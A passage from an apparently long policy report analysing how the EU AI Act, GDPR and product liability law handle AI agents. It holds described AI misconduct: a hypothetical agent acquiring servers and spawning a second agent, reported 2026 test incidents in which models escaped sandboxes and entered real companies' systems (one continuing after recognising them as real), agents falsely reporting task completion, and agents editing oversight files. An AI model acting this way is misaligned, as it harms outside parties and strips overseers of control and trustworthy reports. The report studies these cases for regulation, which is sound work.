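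Risky requests succeeded less often in the first turn than in most later turns, and they succeeded most often between the third and tenth turns. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1% of all cases but in 72% of those that escalated slowly. It did well when the risky request came early, so a test made up of isolated requests would have made it look safer than it was. Devstral 2512, however, failed every time in the scenarios with an early risky request, so slow escalation is not always more dangerous.

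These results are a good reason to test sequences, but they don't show that harm can arise from steps that are all harmless on their own. Every risk scenario contains at least one identifiable risky request, and a filter that examined this request or the resulting file could have caught it. Bisconti and colleagues expect fairly standard controls, such as write filters and human approval for sensitive files, to reduce the failures. They also ran each scenario only once, so the figures for individual models are rough, and several of the nine models were small and inexpensive.

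Another result shows why a low failure rate is not enough on its own. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex through different agent software, its failure rate fell to 3.8%, mostly because it did almost nothing. It changed files in only 6.4% of the harmless tasks, compared with 91.9% before.

### Logs that show what changed

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after the sale. An agent seems well suited to this, because its loop already depends on a running record.

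However, a list of steps may not show why an agent's behaviour changed. Suppose the shop's agent rejected applicants without retail experience in the morning and accepted similar ones in the afternoon. The log would contain both decisions, but might not show whether the difference was random or came from a note the agent stored at noon. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, so that someone can replay its decisions. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can distinguish drift from ordinary variation. Bisconti and colleagues add that logs should let people identify sequences of plausible actions that together produce an unsafe result.

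The log also leaves out work done by other agents. On day 20 the shop's agent started another firm's agent on a rented server. The first agent's log would show what it asked for and received, but not what the second agent did in between.

### Human oversight and the stop button

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

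Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Act treats halting a system as straightforward. An agent may act faster than a person can follow, it may place orders or make payments that nobody can undo, and there may be no clear safe state to return to. They give the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 before anyone could have stopped it and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service.

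The photo shop's owner could press stop on day 21 and halt the first agent, which she had bought, but the second agent and the server rental that the first agent had started would continue, and rent would still come due.

This is a fair criticism of many agents, but Article 14 demands more than the criticism suggests. It requires the provider to supply a procedure that brings the system to a safe state, as far as that is proportionate, rather than merely assuming that such a state exists. A provider whose high-risk agent can start other agents but cannot stop them has arguably failed to comply. The provider could make the agent record every account, server and helper it adds, and have the stop procedure close each one. Gardhouse and Oueslati would probably approve, because they also complain that Article 14 relies more on human attention than on technical measures such as anomaly detection.

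No one can press a stop button in time to prevent an irreversible action that takes a second. Nannini and colleagues conclude that if such an action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a person must be able to intervene before it happens. To keep this practical, they suggest pausing only the steps that depend on that person's decision. While the agent waited for the owner to approve its shortlist of applicants, it could keep ordering paper.

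Approval is useless if the agent can get around it. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight during training, if evasion earned it higher scores, and may do so even when its instructions forbid it. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An overseer who reads only the agent's summaries would miss this. In *Boiling the Frog*, the models did worst with the files that set the rules for human control. Bisconti and colleagues sensibly conclude that an oversight rule should never be stored in a file that the agent can edit.

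### Monitoring by the shop and the provider

Once the shop uses the agent, the shop becomes a deployer, and Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to a competent person, ensure the data it controls is relevant, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties of care, but they treat the duty to suspend the system as absolute once the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk.

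Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties too light, because the deployer chooses an agent's tools, permissions and working environment and may be best able to control it. The shop's owner gave the agent a payment card and access to customers' photos. Article 26 did not require her to ask whether it needed them, unless the provider's instructions did. A provider could close part of this gap by writing precise instructions. If the instructions set a €200 limit on the card, for example, the shop would have a legal duty to follow it.

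Deployers also have a reason to limit their monitoring. Reed and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring produces evidence of failures and creates duties to intervene, whereas a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. They describe this as a general problem of regulation, but it is worse with agents, whose behaviour is already hard to observe.

Under Article 72, the provider must also monitor the system throughout its life, collecting and analysing performance data to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. Of all the duties, this one comes closest to examining a course of conduct. For instance, a provider with hundreds of customers could discover that its agent tends to favour younger applicants after three weeks of use, which no single shop would have enough data to notice.

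How providers should look for such patterns is still undecided. The Act originally provided for a binding template for monitoring plans, but the European Union has replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Providers can therefore design monitoring that suits agents, but they can also choose to count only crashes and complaints.

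Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A company that makes both the agent and its underlying model will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory ranking on day 14 could qualify. The wasted €3,200 would not, and it is doubtful whether the deletion of the photos would, because the definition does not mention data.

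Of these duties, incident reporting fits the input-output framing most closely, because an incident triggers it. If the agent gradually came to disfavour older applicants, each rejection might look defensible, and the 15-day reporting period would have no obvious start date. The provider might recognise the breach only from the monitoring data it collects under Article 72, so reporting gradual harm depends on good monitoring.

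### When drift becomes a substantial modification

An agent can change so much in use that the original conformity assessment no longer describes it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using the system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider settled in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

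Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of runtime behavioural drift:

- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses from a documented list of tools, uses information from the current session or retrieves stored documents. This is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning.** The agent's weights change in response to data from its use. This may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. As Osmond and Jego observed, standard agents don't learn in this way.
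- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new uses for its tools, builds up a memory that alters its behaviour, goes beyond its documented uses by combining tools, or learns to avoid oversight. The provider may not even know that this has happened.

Emergent drift fits poorly with the EU product law from which the AI Act takes its concept of substantial modification. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, treats a software change as creating a new product if three conditions are met. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate. It must change the hazard or increase the risk. Someone must also make the modified product available or put it into service. These conditions suit an update that a manufacturer releases on a particular day, but drift has no release date and nobody supplies the agent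 again. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

Article 43(4) removes some of the tension because it expressly covers a system that stays with the same deployer. Timing is still difficult, because the shop's agent on day 25 might behave very differently from the one the provider assessed, even though no single day's change was large enough to matter.

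A provider might try to avoid the problem by writing in its documentation that the agent "may acquire new tools as needed", so that almost any change would look foreseen. But the provider has to decide on such changes in advance and assess the system with them, and it can hardly test tools it has not specified. Authorities will have to decide how much detail the documentation needs.

Nannini and colleagues' conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot comply rests largely on this point. A provider that cannot detect drift cannot know whether the agent is still within the limits of its assessment. They presented their conclusion in April 2026 as the current legal position, but the requirements for listed uses will not apply until December 2027. The conclusion also depends heavily on the drift being untraceable. A provider that regularly saved the agent's state and compared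 its behaviour with the original tests would have a much better case for compliance.

### Day 20: a rented server and a second agent

Whether the agent changed in law on day 20 depends on each part of the definition in Article 3(23).

1. **Was there a change to the AI system?** The server only supplied computing power, and moving software to a larger computer does not normally change the software. The second agent is different if it took over part of the work. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system when they jointly influence a decision about a person. That passage concerns classification, but an authority could reason similarly here.
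2. **Had the provider foreseen it?** If the first assessment covered the use of outside agents, and set limits on which ones and for what, the answer is yes. If the documentation mentioned only email, a browser and a payment card, the provider could not easily claim to have planned for a second agent. A browser made it possible to find one, but that is not the same as planning for it.
3. **Did it affect compliance or the intended purpose?** If the second agent resized photos, probably not. If it scored job applicants, the shop might have no logs of its work, no evidence that anyone had tested it for bias, and no means of stopping it. Compliance with several requirements would be in doubt.

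The rented server was therefore probably not a substantial modification. The second agent counted as one only if it took part in the high-risk work and the provider had not planned for it. Adding a second agent could have no legal effect or require a new assessment, depending on the task the first agent gave it.

Bisconti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an agent that rewrites the file containing its own limits. They argue that this may be a substantial modification, which should lead to a new assessment.

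In the shop, the change is more likely to go unnoticed. Article 43(4) works well when a company decides to change a system, because the company can assess the change first. On day 20 no person decided to make the change, and the provider might not find out until weeks later. The Act would work better if the provider built the agent to ask for approval before adding any component that the provider had not already assessed.

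### Money, accounts and computing power

These duties depend on risks to people, compliance with the requirements, the intended purpose or a serious incident, not on whether an agent has acquired money, accounts or computing power. The shop's agent could turn its €5,000 into €50,000, open 40 accounts and rent 100 servers without crossing any threshold in them. The Act counts computing power only when it identifies the most capable general-purpose models, and it then counts the computing power used to train a model, not what an agent later rents.

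Acquired resources can still matter indirectly. A provider may have to treat them as a source of risk under Article 9 or record them under Article 12, and an overseer may notice a sudden increase as an anomaly. In each case, someone has to connect the resources to a risk that the Act recognises. For example, if an agent that ranks applicants acquires forty new accounts, that is a reason to look more closely at it, but only because of how it might affect the applicants.

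The cybersecurity part of Article 15 comes closest to controlling resources directly. Nannini and colleagues point out that one agent may hold login details for customer records, email, cloud servers and payments at once. They interpret Article 15 as requiring limits in the software that connects the agent to its tools, because a model may not follow a written instruction. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them. They also recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to perform. Together, these measures would make it much harder for an agent to accumulate access over a month.

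Article 15's cybersecurity rules, however, target outsiders who attack or misuse a system. Nobody attacked the shop's agent when it opened a supplier account, and it used only the browser and card it already had. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that existing defences do not stop agents from using permissions they legitimately hold to gain authority. The Act's duties also leave this behaviour uncovered.

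### Can standards supply the detail?

Defenders of the Act can reply that its existing duties are enough but need more detail. Articles 9 and 72 already cover the whole life of a system, so critics are wrong to say that the Act treats an agent as fixed at release. Bisconti and colleagues see the failures in their benchmark as shortfalls against existing obligations, and want faster work on technical standards instead of new institutions. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

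According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider would need to address drift by saving versions of the agent's state and continuously comparing the agent's behaviour with the results of the conformity assessment. If the difference passed a set threshold, an automatic alert would start a reassessment. The provider would also follow a written procedure to decide whether a change was substantial. These measures do not require an amendment to the Act.

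The standards are far behind schedule. In early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. Those on risk management, logging and oversight, robustness, cybersecurity, data and bias were still working drafts, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. The risk management draft had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. By October, the quality management standard was still the only one published. It helps a provider organise its compliance work but relies on the unpublished standards for most of the technical content.

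The finished standards may not suit agents. The Future Society, the research organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, has predicted that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A draft international guide to human oversight, which is separate from the EU standards, assumes a bounded system that presents individual outputs to a human reviewer. If the European drafters made the same assumption, they would bring an input-output framing into duties whose legal wording avoids it. Nannini and colleagues also concede that adequate methods for evaluating drift among several agents have not yet been published, so there is little for a standard to prescribe.

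Even excellent standards could not extend the duties they explain. They could specify how often a provider must check whether an agent still ranks applicants fairly, but they could not require a new assessment because a bank balance had grown, or apply the high-risk requirements to an agent whose provider had kept it out of that tier.

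## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and the 2026 testing incidents

The high-risk duties apply only if an agent's intended purpose includes a listed use or a product-safety role. The AI Act also covers agents through the general-purpose model inside them, whatever their intended purpose. If the provider of the photo shop's agent had excluded recruitment in every document, the agent would have stayed out of the high-risk tier, but the company that trained the model would still have had the same duties. For the most capable models, those duties include assessing whether people could lose control of the models.

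The AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Twelve days before the Commission gained that power, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into another company's systems.

### Which models count as having systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

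The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its number of users, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

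The threshold is easy to apply because a company knows before training roughly how much computing power it will use. But it is a rough guide to what a model can do as an agent, since that also depends on the software around the model. In *Boiling the Frog*, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex did almost nothing once the researchers ran it through different agent software. Annex XIII lets the Commission take tools into account, but only by examining models one at a time.

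Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

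### The Code of Practice and loss of control

The safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a method for complying with Article 55, which does not prescribe one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

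A signatory works through five steps:

1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Evaluate.** It tests the model for each risk, with tools and agent software similar to those the model will have in use.
3. **Decide.** It compares the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance, and judges whether the risk is acceptable.
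4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, or restricts or holds back the model, and assesses it again.
5. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, keeps the report up to date and reports serious incidents.

The Code also expects lighter checks during development, for example when a model gains new tools.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is the clearest departure from the input-output framing in the three regimes. The risk concerns the relationship between people and a model over time, so no single output amounts to a loss of control. To assess this risk, a company has to ask how far ahead the model can plan, whether it tends to evade oversight, and what it could do if it gained more resources.

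The Code lists factors that can contribute to systemic risk, including access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. The shop's agent rented a server and started a second agent on day 20, and the Code mentions both kinds of acquisition, which the high-risk duties barely address. But the Code is about large-scale harm, so a company that trains models must consider whether thousands of agents might acquire servers and escape supervision, while it can reasonably ignore a single shop that overspends by €3,200.

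The Code is vague about what to do about agents. One passage cited on the European Commission's help page suggests techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but does not specify which would be enough. The Code sets no limits on the money or accounts an agent may control, or on how long it may run unattended. It also lets each company define its own acceptable level of risk. Gardhouse and colleagues credit the Code with extensive requirements on misuse and cybersecurity, but warn that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

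### What happened in the tests

The companies that reported incidents in 2026 were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems, a kind of test the Code calls for. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had some or all of their usual safeguards switched off so that the tests would show their full ability.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that a group of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and made it public the week before OpenAI's report, and OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity on its side.

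The group included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release and has since deactivated. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report identified the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion and found that training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour that led to it.

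OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, across three incidents, a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest incident was in April. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular meant that they did. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

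The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned its way back to the belief that everything was simulated. Its actions affected a security company that it did not know existed.
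- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 also showed how an agent acquires resources while pursuing a goal. To continue, it needed an online account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for the phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. Nobody had given it any of these tasks. Anthropic says the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

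Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Google's incidents happened in May, also in tests run by Irregular, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* learned of them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular says that it notified the relevant labs in late July. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) summarises a statement in which Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that the companies suffered no damage, and that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment,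 meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

Anthropic similarly calls its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. That seems fair for a model that wrongly believed it was in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was not in one. The distinction matters little under the Code, which lists weak human oversight and poorly secured infrastructure as sources of risk alongside a model's own tendencies.

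The incidents are weaker evidence against controls on individual actions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and a person watching the logs could have intervened long before the end of a run. These controls were missing because of how the companies ran the tests. The important period for the law is therefore before release, when the AI Act's coverage is least certain.

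### Do the duties apply before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they reach the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. On a literal reading, OpenAI's prototype was never a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so Article 55 did not apply to it.

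The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Act's text gives this reading some support. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development, and a company may have to notify the Commission of a model before its training is complete. Both rules would achieve little if the duties began only at release.

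The two readings are easiest to reconcile for a model that reaches the market, because the company then has to account for the model's whole life, including earlier tests. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been on the market already, since OpenAI contrasts it with a "pre-release" model, so Article 55 very probably applied to it during the test. Whether Article 55 applied to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may depend on whether each run took place before or after release, and on how far back the Commission's reading extends.

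Models that a company keeps for itself are much harder to bring within the Act. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. OpenAI's prototype fitted that description until it left the test environment. If it then reached personal data in someone else's systems, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody's rights were affected. But if a company loses the exemption only because of the accident, the duties do not require it to take precautions beforehand.

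Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all meant to stay inside a simulation, so a court would have to decide whether the exception depends on what the developer planned or on what happened. The exception is more likely to cover a trial that deliberately gives a system internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions such a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body outside the EU, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

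Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not yet agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origin in product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market. He sees a similar problem in product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If a model escaped, courts would have to decide whether the AI company could simply say it did not want this to happen, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent it.

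Of the arguments about this part of the Act, Gori's criticism best supports the thesis that EU law focuses on the wrong moment. The duties cover conduct over time, and "loss of control" describes what happened at OpenAI better than any concept in the high-risk rules. The uncertainty arises because the meaning of "model" depends on the date of release. A company could keep a prototype internal for two years and use it to run thousands of agents in that time without reaching that date. The Commission's reading would largely close this gap if the EU's Court of Justice accepted it, but the Court has not yet had to rule on the question.

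### Which incidents must a company report?

The duty to report has a similar but smaller problem. It uses the definition of a serious incident that applies to high-risk systems. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes that definition, an AI *system* must have caused one of the listed harms, and a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible. A model that enters a company's servers and copies data may cause none of these harms. The Code is more helpful here because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

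OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but filed no report about a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, during training. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to get internet access for harmless tasks, and it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

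A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), which suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. OpenAI has a reasonable defence under the wording of the Act, because a four-day pause in registrations is a nuisance but reversible, and it is not obvious that anyone's property suffered serious harm. The defence is weaker under the Code if the researchers are right. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

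Regulators need reports of minor incidents more than the definition suggests. The RubyGems episode came two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and a report of it would have been a useful warning. Reporting it would have had little downside, since the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The AI Office's powers

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers the Commission exercises through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Act applies whichever is higher.

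The Commission considers these powers sufficient. When a journalist asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes another statement from that month, in which the spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

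A recall would not have affected OpenAI's prototype, which was never for sale and which OpenAI had switched off by 28 July. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, shares the Commission's confidence in its powers, but he speaks of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can always say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident.

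Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their promises in the Code, and restricting models' internet access until the companies have solved the safety problems. Both ideas suit agents better than a recall, because they concern how a company runs a model and what the model can access. The AI Office could ask for such restrictions as a corrective measure once an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. For a model in testing, the Office would first have to establish that the Act applies, which is disputed.

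Timing is another obstacle. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaches of duties that already existed. A company could object that a fine for the intrusions would be retroactive, but that objection would not cover a refusal to answer the AI Office's questions afterwards.

### Enforcement so far

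The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also wrote to providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

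On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen listed much the same subjects as the August letters, so the requests may have been those letters. As of early December, the Commission did not seem to have publicly gone further than requesting information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, has argued that such requests are not enough to enforce the Act.

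The AI Office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 145 people in the whole Office, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was gaining 38 more people, but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

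More staff would help, but the Office would still depend heavily on the companies' own records. Anthropic found its three incidents within two days of starting its review because it had kept transcripts of every run and could search them. The AI Office could not have started such a search, since it did not know there was anything to find. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either. If a lab kept poorer records or did not search them, similar intrusions could easily stay hidden from the regulator too.

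## Who is responsible when several companies build and run an agent

The misunderstanding that gave Claude internet access during testing involved only two companies, Anthropic and Irregular. An agent in everyday use can involve many more. By day 20, the photo shop's agent relied on the company that trained its language model, the software company that built the agent, the shop, the firms that provided the payment card and the rented server, and the maker of the second agent. The three regimes divide responsibility among these companies differently.

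### Controllers, manufacturers and providers

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which handle the data for a controller under a written contract and on its instructions. A processor needs the controller's permission before it passes the work to another processor. If it starts deciding for itself why and how to process the data, it becomes a controller for that processing. Companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but a person can exercise her rights against any of them.

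The EU's Court of Justice decides who is responsible for personal data separately for each processing operation. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

Under product liability law, the manufacturer is the company that makes the product or sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer controlled its integration and the component made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer, but can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect.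 The law does not make a company liable for merely using a product.

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. Distributors, such as resellers, have smaller duties. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a distributor of a high-risk system has to check that the system carries the CE marking and comes with instructions and a declaration of conformity.

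The table assumes that the software company runs the shop's agent in the cloud, using another company's model.

| Company | GDPR | Product liability | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Processor, if it runs the model for the software company | Manufacturer of a component | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Software company | Processor | Manufacturer | Provider of the agent |
| Photo shop | Controller | None, unless it substantially modifies the agent | Deployer, and sometimes provider |
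| Payment firm | Controller of its own payment records | Usually none | None |
| Server firm | Processor, if personal data reaches the server | Usually none | None |
| Maker of the second agent | None, if its software runs only on the rented server | Manufacturer of the second agent | Provider of the second agent |

The shop has the heaviest role under the GDPR and none under product liability law, while the software company's position is almost the reverse. Technical arrangements that the shop never sees can change these roles. If the software company ran an open model on its own servers, the model maker would not handle the shop's data, so it would have no GDPR role for that data. If the model maker kept the shop's orders to train its next model for its own benefit, it would become a controller.

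The roles also affect who supervises each company. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office generally supervises an agent when companies in the same group make both the agent and its model. A national authority still supervises an unrelated business that uses the agent. If that business used the agent to rank job applicants, the AI Office could examine the agent while a national authority examined the business's use of it and a data protection authority examined the handling of the applications.

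### Why autonomy does not excuse the controller

Reed and colleagues treat the choice of an agent as a decision about the purposes and means of processing. This is persuasive, because otherwise a company could shed responsibility by delegating more to the agent. Unlike an employee who takes customer data for her own ends, an agent cannot become a controller, because it is not a legal person.

The argument is stronger for means than for purposes. An owner who asks for more sales has clearly left the method to the agent, but it is less natural to say that she decided to recruit. Still, the agent was recruiting for her shop, and no other company was a better candidate for controller.

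The argument also doesn't show that the shop is the *only* controller. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, distinguishes technical details from essential means, such as which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. Only a controller may decide the essential means. An agent decides both essential means and technical details while it works. If the software company had designed the agent to keep summaries of customers indefinitely, or to send their data to a favoured partner, it might well be a joint controller with the shop.

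Reed and colleagues support their argument with three sets of cases, which are less direct than they first appear:

- **The Dutch tax authority.** For the rejection of the tax authority's defence, Reed and colleagues cite the data protection authority's advice on a bill about redress for the benefits scandal, not an enforcement decision. That advice is evidence of the regulator's view but weak as a precedent.
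- **ChatGPT in Italy.** Reed and colleagues explain the Italian authority's temporary ban of March 2023 by saying that ChatGPT was deciding autonomously to include personal data in its outputs. Most of the authority's stated grounds concerned OpenAI's own conduct: it had not informed people, had no apparent legal basis for collecting training data and did not check users' ages. Only the complaint about inaccurate information concerned what the model wrote.
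- **Clearview AI.** In decisions from 2021 and 2022, the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held the company responsible for software that had collected and indexed more than three billion images of faces. But Clearview had built the software to do exactly that.

These cases support the rule that a company is responsible for software it has chosen to run, though none involved an agent that took up a purpose nobody had given it. Extending the rule to the photo shop seems right, but the extension rests more on the reasoning of Reed and colleagues than on the decisions they cite.

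### Knowledge in one company, control in another

Reed and colleagues are also among the main critics of placing all responsibility on the user. They argue that AI supply chains separate the knowledge and control that Fraser and Suzor want to see together. A model's maker knows its weaknesses and the customers know how they plan to use it, but neither knows what the other does. Companies in between adapt the model for a particular kind of work, often with less expertise than its maker.

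The deletion of the family photos on day 26 could easily have happened this way. The model maker might have known from its tests that the model sometimes deletes files to free space. The software company knew it had given the agent a delete function without a recycle bin. The shop knew a customer had asked it to keep her photos. Any one of them could have prevented the loss if it had known what the other two knew.

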